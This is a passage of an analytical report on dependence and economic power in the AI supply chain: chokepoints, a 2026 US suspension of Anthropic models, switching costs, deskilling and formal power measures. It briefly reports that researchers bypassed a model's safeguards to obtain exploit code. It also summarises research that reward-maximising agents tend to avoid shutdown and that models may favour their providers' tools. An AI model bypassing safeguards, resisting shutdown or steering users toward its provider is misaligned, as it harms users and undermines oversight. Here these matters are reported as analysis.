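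Using a hub as leverage also gives others a reason to replace it. After the United States imposed financial sanctions on Russia in 2014, China built its own payment system, CIPS, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. It is much smaller than SWIFT, but Fishman sees it as insurance that China could expand in a crisis. But people have little reason to leave a hub if the main alternatives carry the same risk. In the three years after Western governments froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen, whose governments had joined the freeze.

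### When dependence runs both ways

China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many other products. In April 2025, after the United States sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export several rare earths. In June, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered the market", and the two governments announced a framework deal. To keep supplies coming, the United States eased some of its threats.

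Fishman explains that this threat was so effective because the US stood to lose far more than China. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and rare-earth magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimated that losing 30% of the American supply of just one of these metals, neodymium, would reduce US output by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. The comparison leaves out damage from American retaliation, but China could absorb a good deal of it and still lose less.

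The episode also casts doubt on one of Drezner's examples. He judged that China had weakened its long-run ability to coerce others by withholding rare earths from Japan during a 2010 dispute. Fifteen years later, China's position was still strong enough to make the United States change course. Customers may start looking for substitutes right after a cutoff and still depend on the same supplier many years later.

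In their August 2025 essay *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman called the June deal a turning point because the United States, after using chokepoints against others for more than two decades, now had to defend itself against theirs. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an issue of Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter from the same month, accused the Trump administration of weakening the agencies that analyze information and coordinate policy. Under Farrell and Newman's second condition, this would reduce American leverage even if the United States kept every hub it controlled.

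At the World Economic Forum in 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney accused great powers of using economic integration as a weapon. The journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Farrell in February about weaponized interdependence as the idea behind Carney's speech. That month, Vice President JD Vance brought together ministers from more than 50 countries to try to break China's hold on rare earths. A new rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to start producing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that the United States could end China's leverage in two years, but even two years would leave China plenty of time to restrict exports again.

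## Do AI suppliers hold chokepoints?

Some AI suppliers hold chokepoints. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another does most of the packaging that AI chips require. Users of AI models have more suppliers, but nearly all the best models come from the United States and China, so either government can restrict access to many of them at once. In June 2026, the US government cut off access to two models made by the American company Anthropic.

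### From lithography to applications

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is using the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The last column of the table gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

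| Layer | Main suppliers | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography for the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | About 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% together | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip design software | Three firms, 74% together | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud services | Three firms, 63% together | 1,410 | 7.1 |
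| Use of AI models | Largest provider, 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |

The figure for model use is from July 2026, and the others are mostly from 2025. ASML is a Dutch company whose machines print the finest circuits. Factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced logic chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, packages processors and fast memory together into accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia sells about 86% of these accelerators.

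An AI model needs all of these layers, so competition among cloud companies doesn't make up for having only one lithography company. The layers are positively connected, like the café's beans and customers, while rival suppliers within a layer are negatively connected.

Market shares don't show how long a replacement takes, which matters just as much for dependence. A chipmaker that lost access to ASML's most advanced machines would have no other supplier. Replacing a cloud provider with one's own data center can take years. In the United States, a new power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's planned £750 million national supercomputer should arrive in 2030. Switching to another AI model can be much faster, depending on what a user has built around the old one.

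Far more companies make applications, the last layer. But having two rival applications won't protect a user if both run on the same model and that model goes offline. Reaching the same model through two clouds won't either. In June 2026, companies that used Anthropic's models through different cloud platforms all lost them at the same time.

Akimitsu also explained why the main threat from a chokepoint may be a refusal to sell rather than a higher price. If the metal gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, doubling the price of gallium raises the cost of the chip by only 0.1%, but a factory without gallium can't make the chip. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and it banned exports to the United States in 2024. Because these sales are worth little, the seller also loses little revenue by refusing, as was the case with rare earths.

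### A map of 9,700 organizations

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) studied who deals with whom. They started with 36 developers of large models, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For each developer, they ran automated Google searches for partnerships and deals in every month since November 2022. They then used a language model to go through over 13,000 documents and record relationships, such as one company supplying chips to another or investing in it.

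The dataset covers about 9,700 organizations. The researchers checked 50 records against their sources on five points. They found 45 correct on all five and one with an error, and couldn't fully check the other four. For most of their analysis, they excluded organizations that appeared fewer than three times, leaving 4,520.

Google had the most ties, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google also had the highest betweenness centrality. The best-connected tenth of companies accounted for 80% of the recorded relationships. Hardware, the most concentrated part of the network, included 740 companies but was as concentrated as a market of about 18 equal firms. These figures count relationships rather than sales, and Cen and colleagues expected revenue figures to show more concentration.

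To look for chokepoints, they divided the network into communities of organizations with many ties in common and counted each organization's partners outside its community. Google again came first overall, with 574. Among hardware companies, Nvidia had 165 and TSMC only 27, while ASML did not make the top ten.

This method helps find companies that connect different parts of the industry, but it is not good at finding chokepoints, because a supplier like ASML can have few customers and still be impossible for them to replace. A different score, which ranks suppliers above the organizations they supply, put TSMC first among the better-covered suppliers. That score comes closer to Emerson's idea of dependence, though a supplier can be far up the chain and still have many rivals.

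The choice of the first 36 companies also affects the results. The 15 organizations with the most ties were all on that list or belonged to the same company as one that was. Searching for a company by name turns up its deals, so the ranking is poor evidence that Google is more important than TSMC. Cen and colleagues acknowledged that their coverage is best around large model developers. They also searched from San Francisco, mainly for English documents, and could not see private contracts. About 80% of the relationships appeared in only one document in a given month.

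They concluded that concentration is increasing as the network grows. The share held by the best-connected tenth supports this. But they also reported a rise in the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration index, which means concentration fell by that measure. The trend is therefore unclear.

The dataset is better evidence of how closely some firms depend on each other. Microsoft and OpenAI had a recorded relationship in all 48 months. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and in 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Emerson would call this high cohesion. Cohesion doesn't measure which company has the advantage, because that depends on how easily each could replace the other.

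### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government cited national security without giving specifics. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the department required a license before anyone could provide the models to a foreign person. According to legal commentators, the government had previously enforced such controls on chips and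 model files, but never on access to a running AI model.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026) reports that American officials worried users could unlock Mythos 5's more powerful hacking abilities.

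Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and that other companies' models could find the same vulnerabilities. It warned that applying this standard to every company would stop essentially all new releases of the most advanced models. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass. But the government hadn't published any criteria for such an order, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether this one was justified.

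Britain asked for an exemption. According to Koopman, a source told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone. On June 26, the US government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

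Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security problems, report malicious use to the authorities, and help write standards for later models. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, and computing power for their work.

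Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, usually without any contractual remedy. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so many customers probably lost quality and time but not all access to AI. Fable 5 returned with a new safety filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also made the product slightly more restrictive, because it blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

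Government decisions that summer affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited its newest models to about twenty partners. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* puts the delay for everyone else at twelve days.

### Which relation held the power?

The episode most clearly shows a state's power over a company. Anthropic objected publicly but complied at once, because it depended on the government for legal permission to operate and couldn't get that permission elsewhere. SWIFT was in a similar position when it disconnected Iranian banks.

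The commitments are weaker evidence of this power. Anthropic already worked with government testers, and two days before the order it had called for more government oversight of AI. It might have agreed to some of the terms even if it had not lost access to its customers.

It's less clear that the United States used power over foreign users. Britain lost access because of an order to an American company, and there is no sign that American officials asked Britain for anything in return for restoring it. But the episode showed that they could make such a demand in future. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for closer access to American AI technology.

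The order also hurt the United States, because American users lost the models too. If AI companies learn to verify nationality reliably, a future government could cut off foreigners while Americans keep their access. That would make the threat of a cutoff more credible, even if foreign users were no more dependent than before.

Anthropic seems to have had limited power over its users. It had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for usage instead, but in July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans. Willison (2026) argued in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had made the original plan untenable.

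A government may control a chokepoint at the model layer even though no single company does. Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI, for example, gives a user a different supplier under the same government. Akimitsu found that the developers of advanced models scored only about 500 on the concentration index when counted as separate firms. When grouped by country, they scored about 5,500 for 2026 through July, up from about 3,000 in 2023. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, but the country score is much higher than the firm score in every recent year.

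### Open models as another source of supply

The best evidence against a chokepoint in AI models is that some good models have open weights, which means their developers publish the numbers the models learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models, and no government can remotely turn off a copy that a user has stored.

Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33% for models from American developers. OpenRouter gives its customers access to many models, so they are probably more willing to switch than most AI users. The figures show that people have real alternatives, but not how many businesses elsewhere would use them.

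Many startups rely on open models as well. In a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, an American startup investor, nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski take this figure from a letter by the Little Tech Association, which was lobbying for access to open models and so had a reason to choose it. The figure covers all open-weight models, not only Chinese ones. A company with its own copy of a model can keep using it but still depends on the developer for improvements.

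Open models did not match the best closed ones on every task. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in a simulated attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have had access to the same abilities. For a state, the gap matters most if an attacker has the stronger model and the defender doesn't.

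Running such a model also takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot recommends connecting at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3, so a user who stops depending on a closed model may still depend on Nvidia and TSMC. Marciniak (2026) argues more generally in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that open models lower barriers to entry but leave firms dependent on advanced chips and large clouds.

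Governments can restrict this alternative too. China could stop its companies from publishing future models, and in July reports emerged that the United States was considering limits on Chinese models. Those reports prompted the Little Tech Association to write to American officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. Woodward and Rogoyski concluded that states should store model weights and have enough domestic hardware to run them, instead of relying on a service hosted by others.

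### How dependent states can respond

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several protections because most countries can't afford to train the most advanced models themselves. Their proposals and examples cover all four of Emerson's balancing operations.

| Operation | What a dependent state can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New alternatives | Use suppliers from different countries and keep an open model ready | The hardware usually comes from abroad |
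| Withdrawal | Use weaker models where they are good enough and fix basic security problems | Attackers may have stronger models |
| Giving status, or anything else the supplier values | Offer investment, or access to goods such as Dutch lithography machines | Few states control anything comparable |
| Coalition | Negotiate access together with other states | Each member may prefer a separate deal |

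Finding new alternatives is the most practical of these for many states, if their goals are modest. Running open or licensed models on domestic hardware would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. A single cluster of 100,000 chips, a typical size for work on the most advanced models, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Such a cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much power as the British supercomputer Isambard-AI, which uses about 5 megawatts.

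A country that builds a national data center may only move its dependence to another layer. It could stop renting an American cloud and still be unable to replace its American chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects, about 70% of which involved a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

Pooling resources can help small states. Sharing a supercomputer gives them an alternative supplier, but to form a coalition they would also have to negotiate as one, so that the United States couldn't offer good terms to one member and refuse the rest. In June, Britain instead asked for an exemption of its own.

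Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees, including advance notice and published criteria for restrictions. Such guarantees don't fit any of Emerson's four operations, because the weaker side remains just as dependent and relies on the stronger side to keep its promise. Satellite navigation suggests that such promises may not be enough. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe, despite being an ally, built its own system, Galileo.

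The June outage made British politicians pay more attention to the problem. In July, a parliamentary committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, as eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reported. The government had announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, but more computing power doesn't guarantee access to the best models.

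In August, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent study of what losing access to advanced AI models would cost British consumers and businesses, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Such a study could help the government decide how much an alternative is worth, though it wouldn't itself make Britain less dependent. To measure dependence in Emerson's sense, it would need to compare a model with the best available replacement, because comparing it with no AI at all would exaggerate the loss.

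The United States has also taken precautions against relying on a single supplier. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directs American national security agencies to use models from several suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

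## What makes dependence on AI hard to undo?

Most users of AI can choose among several suppliers when they start. Leaving is harder, because by then they have adapted their software, records, skills and routines. Some of these changes tie them to one supplier, and competition between suppliers can weaken that tie. Others make them dependent on AI in general, and having a second supplier does little to reduce that dependence.

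### A cheap first year

A switching cost is the money or effort a user must spend to replace one supplier with another. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) explained that switching costs arise whenever customers make an investment specific to their current seller, such as learning to use a program, that they would have to repeat for a new one. Users are locked in if these costs keep them with a supplier they would otherwise leave.

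The simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) has two periods and two identical suppliers. Suppose an AI service costs each supplier $10 a year to provide, and changing supplier after the first year would cost a customer $4 in time and trouble. In the second year, the rival can't charge less than $10 without losing money, so leaving would cost the customer at least $14. The current supplier can therefore charge just under $14.

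Both suppliers know this from the start, so they compete for the customer by cutting the first-year price to $6. The customer pays $6 and then $14. The $20 total equals the cost of providing two years of service, and is what the customer would have paid with no switching cost. The supplier has power over the customer in the second year, but the first-year discount makes up for it. In this model, the total is the same whether or not the customer expects the increase, because the suppliers expect it and cut the first-year price accordingly.

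### When the discount falls short

Farrell and Klemperer warned that markets seldom work this well. If the switching cost were $15, the supplier could charge $25 in the second year but would have to pay the customer $5 in the first. Many people would take the $5 and leave. If the supplier charges nothing in the first year instead, the customer pays $25 in total and the supplier keeps $5.

Suppliers may also spend their expected profits on advertising instead of discounts. With a switching cost of $4, the customer would then pay $10 at first and $14 later, and neither side would gain from the extra $4. Even when there is a discount, the person who gets it may not be the one who pays the higher price later, as when a hospital manager signs a cheap contract and a successor has to pay for the renewal.

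A supplier that charges everyone the same price has to compromise between exploiting old customers and attracting new ones. Suppliers with many existing customers tend to charge more, which leaves room for new suppliers. Klemperer concluded that switching costs usually raise profits, but he relied mostly on theory and a little laboratory evidence.

Posted prices for AI models show few signs that developers charge little at first and then raise prices sharply. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied sales on the OpenRouter marketplace and found that developers changed a closed model's posted price in only 4.8% of the months examined. But these data leave out privately negotiated contracts, and a supplier can also exploit locked-in customers by letting quality decline.

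### Hold-up

Individually negotiated contracts between firms carry another risk, which economists call hold-up. When a firm makes an investment that is useful only with one partner, its bargaining position is weaker afterwards. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher that agrees to pay $5,500 a day, just enough to cover $4,000 for the press and $1,500 in running costs.

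Once the press is installed, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500 a day. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and demand a lower price, and the printer is better off accepting anything above $3,500 than losing the publisher. The printer could lose up to $2,000 a day this way, even if many printers and publishers were competing before the press was installed. If there were no other customer nearby, the printer would accept anything above $2,500, which covers the $1,500 in running costs and the $1,000 that the press could earn elsewhere.

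The printer can do the same to a publisher who needs to print urgently, for instance by claiming that the press has broken down. Klein and colleagues thought this helped explain why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait for another printer, generally don't.

Suppose an insurer spends $300,000 connecting its claims system to one AI model, and would have to spend $200,000 to connect it to another. When the contract is up for renewal, the supplier can ask for almost $200,000 more than its rivals would charge. An insurer that expects this might demand a long contract, pay for a backup, or forgo software changes that would otherwise be worthwhile. These precautions cost money even if the supplier never tries to exploit its position.

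### Prompts and integrations

Firms often tune their prompts, the written instructions they give a model, until the model performs well. Much of this work is lost when they change models. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) compared four models on programming problems. Prompts made for a model raised its score by 3.5 points on average, while prompts made for a different model raised it by only 1.3.

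Other tests also gave mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on a language-reasoning task and found that prompts tuned for one model lowered the accuracy of the others by an average of 1.4%. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts between models in 49 combinations. The prompts helped in 31, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. On average, then, a firm that reuses its old prompts with a new model loses most of the benefit of tuning but isn't much worse off than if it had never tuned them.

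These studies measured accuracy but not the effort of switching models. A bank may spend far more on checking that a new model is safe than on rewriting its prompts. Zhang and colleagues expected firms with validated integrations to change models more slowly for this reason. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. These figures are consistent with lock-in, but satisfied customers would also stay with their provider.

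Staying with one supplier takes work too. Developers typically stop serving a model version after about sixteen months, according to Zhang and colleagues, so customers have to retest their systems anyway. The switching cost is only the work that leaving would require beyond what staying requires.

AI agents may reduce that work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that they can carry out much of a migration, for instance by matching data formats and testing new connections. But agents might also create new dependence. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) points to evidence that models can favor particular tools even when others would work equally well. If a coding model kept choosing its own provider's services, the software it wrote would be harder to move to another provider.

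### Stored memory

A chatbot's memory is the information about a user that it carries from one conversation to the next. Users often don't choose what goes into it. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT had stored over 95% of the sampled memories without an explicit instruction, and that 41% of the sample contained sensitive health information. In September 2026, OpenAI began showing users a summary by default instead of the individual memories, which makes it harder for them to know what they would lose by leaving.

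Moving between chatbots has become easier, though. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (2026), most major chatbots let people download their conversations. Google and Meta accept chat files from other services, and Claude can import a summary of another chatbot's memory. Importing chats to Gemini may take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, but that is a short wait to keep years of conversations.

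But a transcript is not the same as the profile that the old chatbot built from it, and people may not want to hand everything to a new company. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, made a free tool called Selective Memory that flags sensitive conversations and lets users choose which to take. Users must install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one, which will put many people off.

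*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* describes another disadvantage. In a dispute over a subscription, the company can cite old conversations, while the customer may have no comparable record. Downloading the history would help even a customer who never leaves. The paper didn't measure how much stored memory keeps people from switching. To find out, researchers could move people to a new chatbot, give only half of them their old memory, and compare how well the chatbot serves the two groups.

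### Lost skills

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors detect growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

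A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter for patients, but the researchers did not randomly assign patients to examinations with or without AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The study also can't show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill after a few weeks without AI.

AI can also keep people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of software tools, and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect, but the experiment covered one short task, so it doesn't show how skilled the two groups would be after a year on the job.

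Losing a skill doesn't always make someone worse off. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS. In Emerson's terms, the loss matters when the old skill was the best available alternative to the AI. Losing a skill also increases dependence on AI in general more than dependence on any one supplier, since a doctor who relies on one company's detection system could probably learn to use another's.

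### Redesigned institutions

An organization can lose its alternative to AI even if its staff keep their skills. Suppose a hospital lets AI read scans overnight and closes its night shift. The radiologists still know how to read scans, but restoring the shift would mean hiring people, writing new schedules and perhaps paying more for night work.

Other organizations can make dependence on AI harder to undo. Farrell and Klemperer used the term "collective switching costs" for the way early users' choices constrain later ones. If insurers start to demand detailed records that only AI can produce cheaply, a clinic can't easily return to its old methods on its own.

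This kind of dependence is poorly measured. For *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies. Average annual spending on language models had risen from about $4.5 million to $7 million in two years, and the companies expected it to reach $11.6 million. These figures show that firms are using more AI, but not how they would cope without it. A firm could learn more by turning off its AI systems for a day and recording which work stops.

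### Reliance in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for signs that chatbots were undermining people's judgment. It covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for the risk that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or make personal decisions for them.

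Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than when they worked on software (under 1%). Signs of actual harm were less common. For example, 0.018% of conversations showed that someone had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

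The study rated users' reliance on the chatbot separately from the risk to their judgment, and found that risk more often in conversations where users seemed to rely on the chatbot more. This is only a correlation, and people in distress may both rely on a chatbot more and be easier to mislead.

The reported rates probably understate actual harm, because people who act on bad advice may never tell the chatbot what happened. The ratings are also imprecise. Over 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A transcript also doesn't show whether the person could have asked a friend, a doctor or another chatbot, so it can't measure dependence in Emerson's sense.

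Users rated the risky conversations more positively than average. Competition among chatbots may therefore do little to reduce this kind of reliance, and could even reward companies that encourage it.

### Several suppliers, one technology

There is strong evidence that some customers switch easily. On OpenRouter, a buyer can change models by editing one piece of text. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue there halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The price of a given level of quality fell by about 70% a year, mainly because companies kept releasing better or cheaper models.

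These figures are weak evidence about customers who can't switch as easily, such as hospitals and banks. They also varied by use. A leading model's share halved in nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play, and it didn't decline for translation. Users may have grown attached to certain models or had less need for better ones.

Large companies, too, commonly use several models. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 81% of companies were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. They nevertheless reported that switching costs were rising. Wang and colleagues work for a16z, an investor in OpenAI, and did not choose the companies at random.

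A company with three AI suppliers doesn't necessarily have two backups, because it may use one model for programming and another for customer service without being ready to replace either. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* notes that companies usually add suppliers instead of replacing them. Routing software can send each request to the most suitable model, but the company still needs to review every supplier's security and reconcile their different bills.

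A backup may also be unavailable when many people need it at once. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't meet demand. If a major supplier went offline, thousands of its customers might turn to the same few alternatives on the same day.

Even a perfect backup supplier would only protect a firm against losing its current one. Suppose a firm earns $100,000 a year more with AI than with its best method without AI, and changing suppliers would cost $5,000. Its current supplier can raise the price by about $5,000 before the firm leaves. But if all AI services became unavailable, the firm would lose the whole $100,000 a year.

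If AI then became cheaper and the firm automated twice as much work, it might stand to lose $200,000, even if switching suppliers still cost $5,000 or less. Falling prices and easy switching can therefore reduce each supplier's power over a firm while making the firm more dependent on AI.

| What the user has adapted | To change AI supplier | To stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and integrations | Retune and retest them | Replace them with other software or staff |
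| Stored memory | Transfer what the services allow | Keep records that people can read and use |
| Staff skills | Learn a new tool | Retrain or hire people |
| Organization of work | Usually change little | Rebuild the old process |

### Do portability rules work?

Portability rules require companies to let customers take data with them when they leave. Since 2018, European data protection law has given people the right to receive the personal data they provided to a company in a computer-readable format. This right fits chat histories, but European regulators' guidance excludes what a company infers about someone, so a chatbot's profile of a user may not be fully covered. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers switch and phases out the fees for doing so. The Act can help a firm move its files, but it can't make another model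 respond to prompts in the same way.

Rules that make switching easier have worked in other markets. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (Viard, 2007) studied a 1993 American rule that let businesses keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. Prices fell, which suggests that switching costs had been keeping them high.

Portability lowers the total price only where the early discount is smaller than the later increase. In the two-period example, a rule that removed the $4 switching cost would change the prices from $6 and $14 to $10 and $10, and the customer would pay the same total. In the case where the first year was free, removing the $15 switching cost would save the customer $5. Portability can also protect customers from hold-up and declining quality.

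Portability can also conflict with privacy. Google's tools for importing chats and memories weren't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or Britain at launch, which Times of AI's *Google Gemini Can Now Import Your ChatGPT and Claude Chats* attributed to local data regulations. The Data Transfer Initiative, a group that promotes portability, has written a common format for exporting conversations, described in its *AI & Data Portability*. A common format helps only if both the company a person wants to leave and the one they want to join use it.

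Portability rules cannot restore lost skills or reopen a closed night shift. To be able to manage without AI, a hospital would have to keep enough staff, have its doctors regularly work without it, and check how well they do.

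## Do measures that count an AI's options register dependence?

In research on whether AI systems would seek power, the best-known formal measures of power are option-based, meaning they equate an agent's power with the range or value of outcomes it can bring about. Such a measure can rise when people come to depend on an AI system, but only if the underlying model includes how people respond to losing their alternatives. Even then, the measure doesn't show how much of the system's power comes from dependence.

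### Empowerment

Empowerment is the maximum information that an agent's actions can carry into its own future observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005) with this formula:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is the agent's sensor reading n steps later, and p(a) is the probability of choosing sequence a. I(A; S) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that S gives about A.

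Someone at a working light switch has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp, because the lamp shows which of two positions they chose. If the lamp does the opposite one time in ten, this falls to 0.53 bits, and if the switch has no effect on the lamp, it falls to zero. When nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart. A robot that can stay put or take one step in any of four directions can reach five squares from the middle of a room (2.3 bits) but only three from a corner (1.6 bits).

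Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general measure of how good a situation is for an animal or a robot, so that designers wouldn't have to write a new objective for every task. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, just as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. They designed their measure, empowerment, to count only effects that the agent itself can perceive. For example, you can make a neuron in your brain fire, but this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result.

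### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined POWER, in capitals, as an agent's average optimal value over many possible goals. They represented a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the environment:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state s. V\*(s, γ) is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from s, when a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The average is over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer change it, and the fraction in front scales the result to a single step's reward.

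Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. With n states to choose from, POWER is n ÷ (n + 1).

Turner and colleagues defined POWER to test the claim that capable agents tend to seek power whatever their goals are. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Agents that maximize their average reward also tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown leaves only one state. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems like these don't support a strong enough claim to show that power-seeking AI is a serious existential risk. That dispute is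 about what AI agents will do, and POWER could be a good measure of an agent's position even if few agents tried to improve theirs.

### Ability without a relation?

Both measures describe what an agent can do, while Emerson's definition of dependence starts from what the other party needs and where else it could get it. So two AI systems with the same abilities might get the same score even if people could easily replace one and a hospital would have to close without the other.

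Some writers on AI have noticed the gap. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes power in terms of how many options an agent has and remarks that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking". Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, notes that most scholars who stress the importance of power in thinking about AI mean "power over" rather than "power to".

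### A service and its rival

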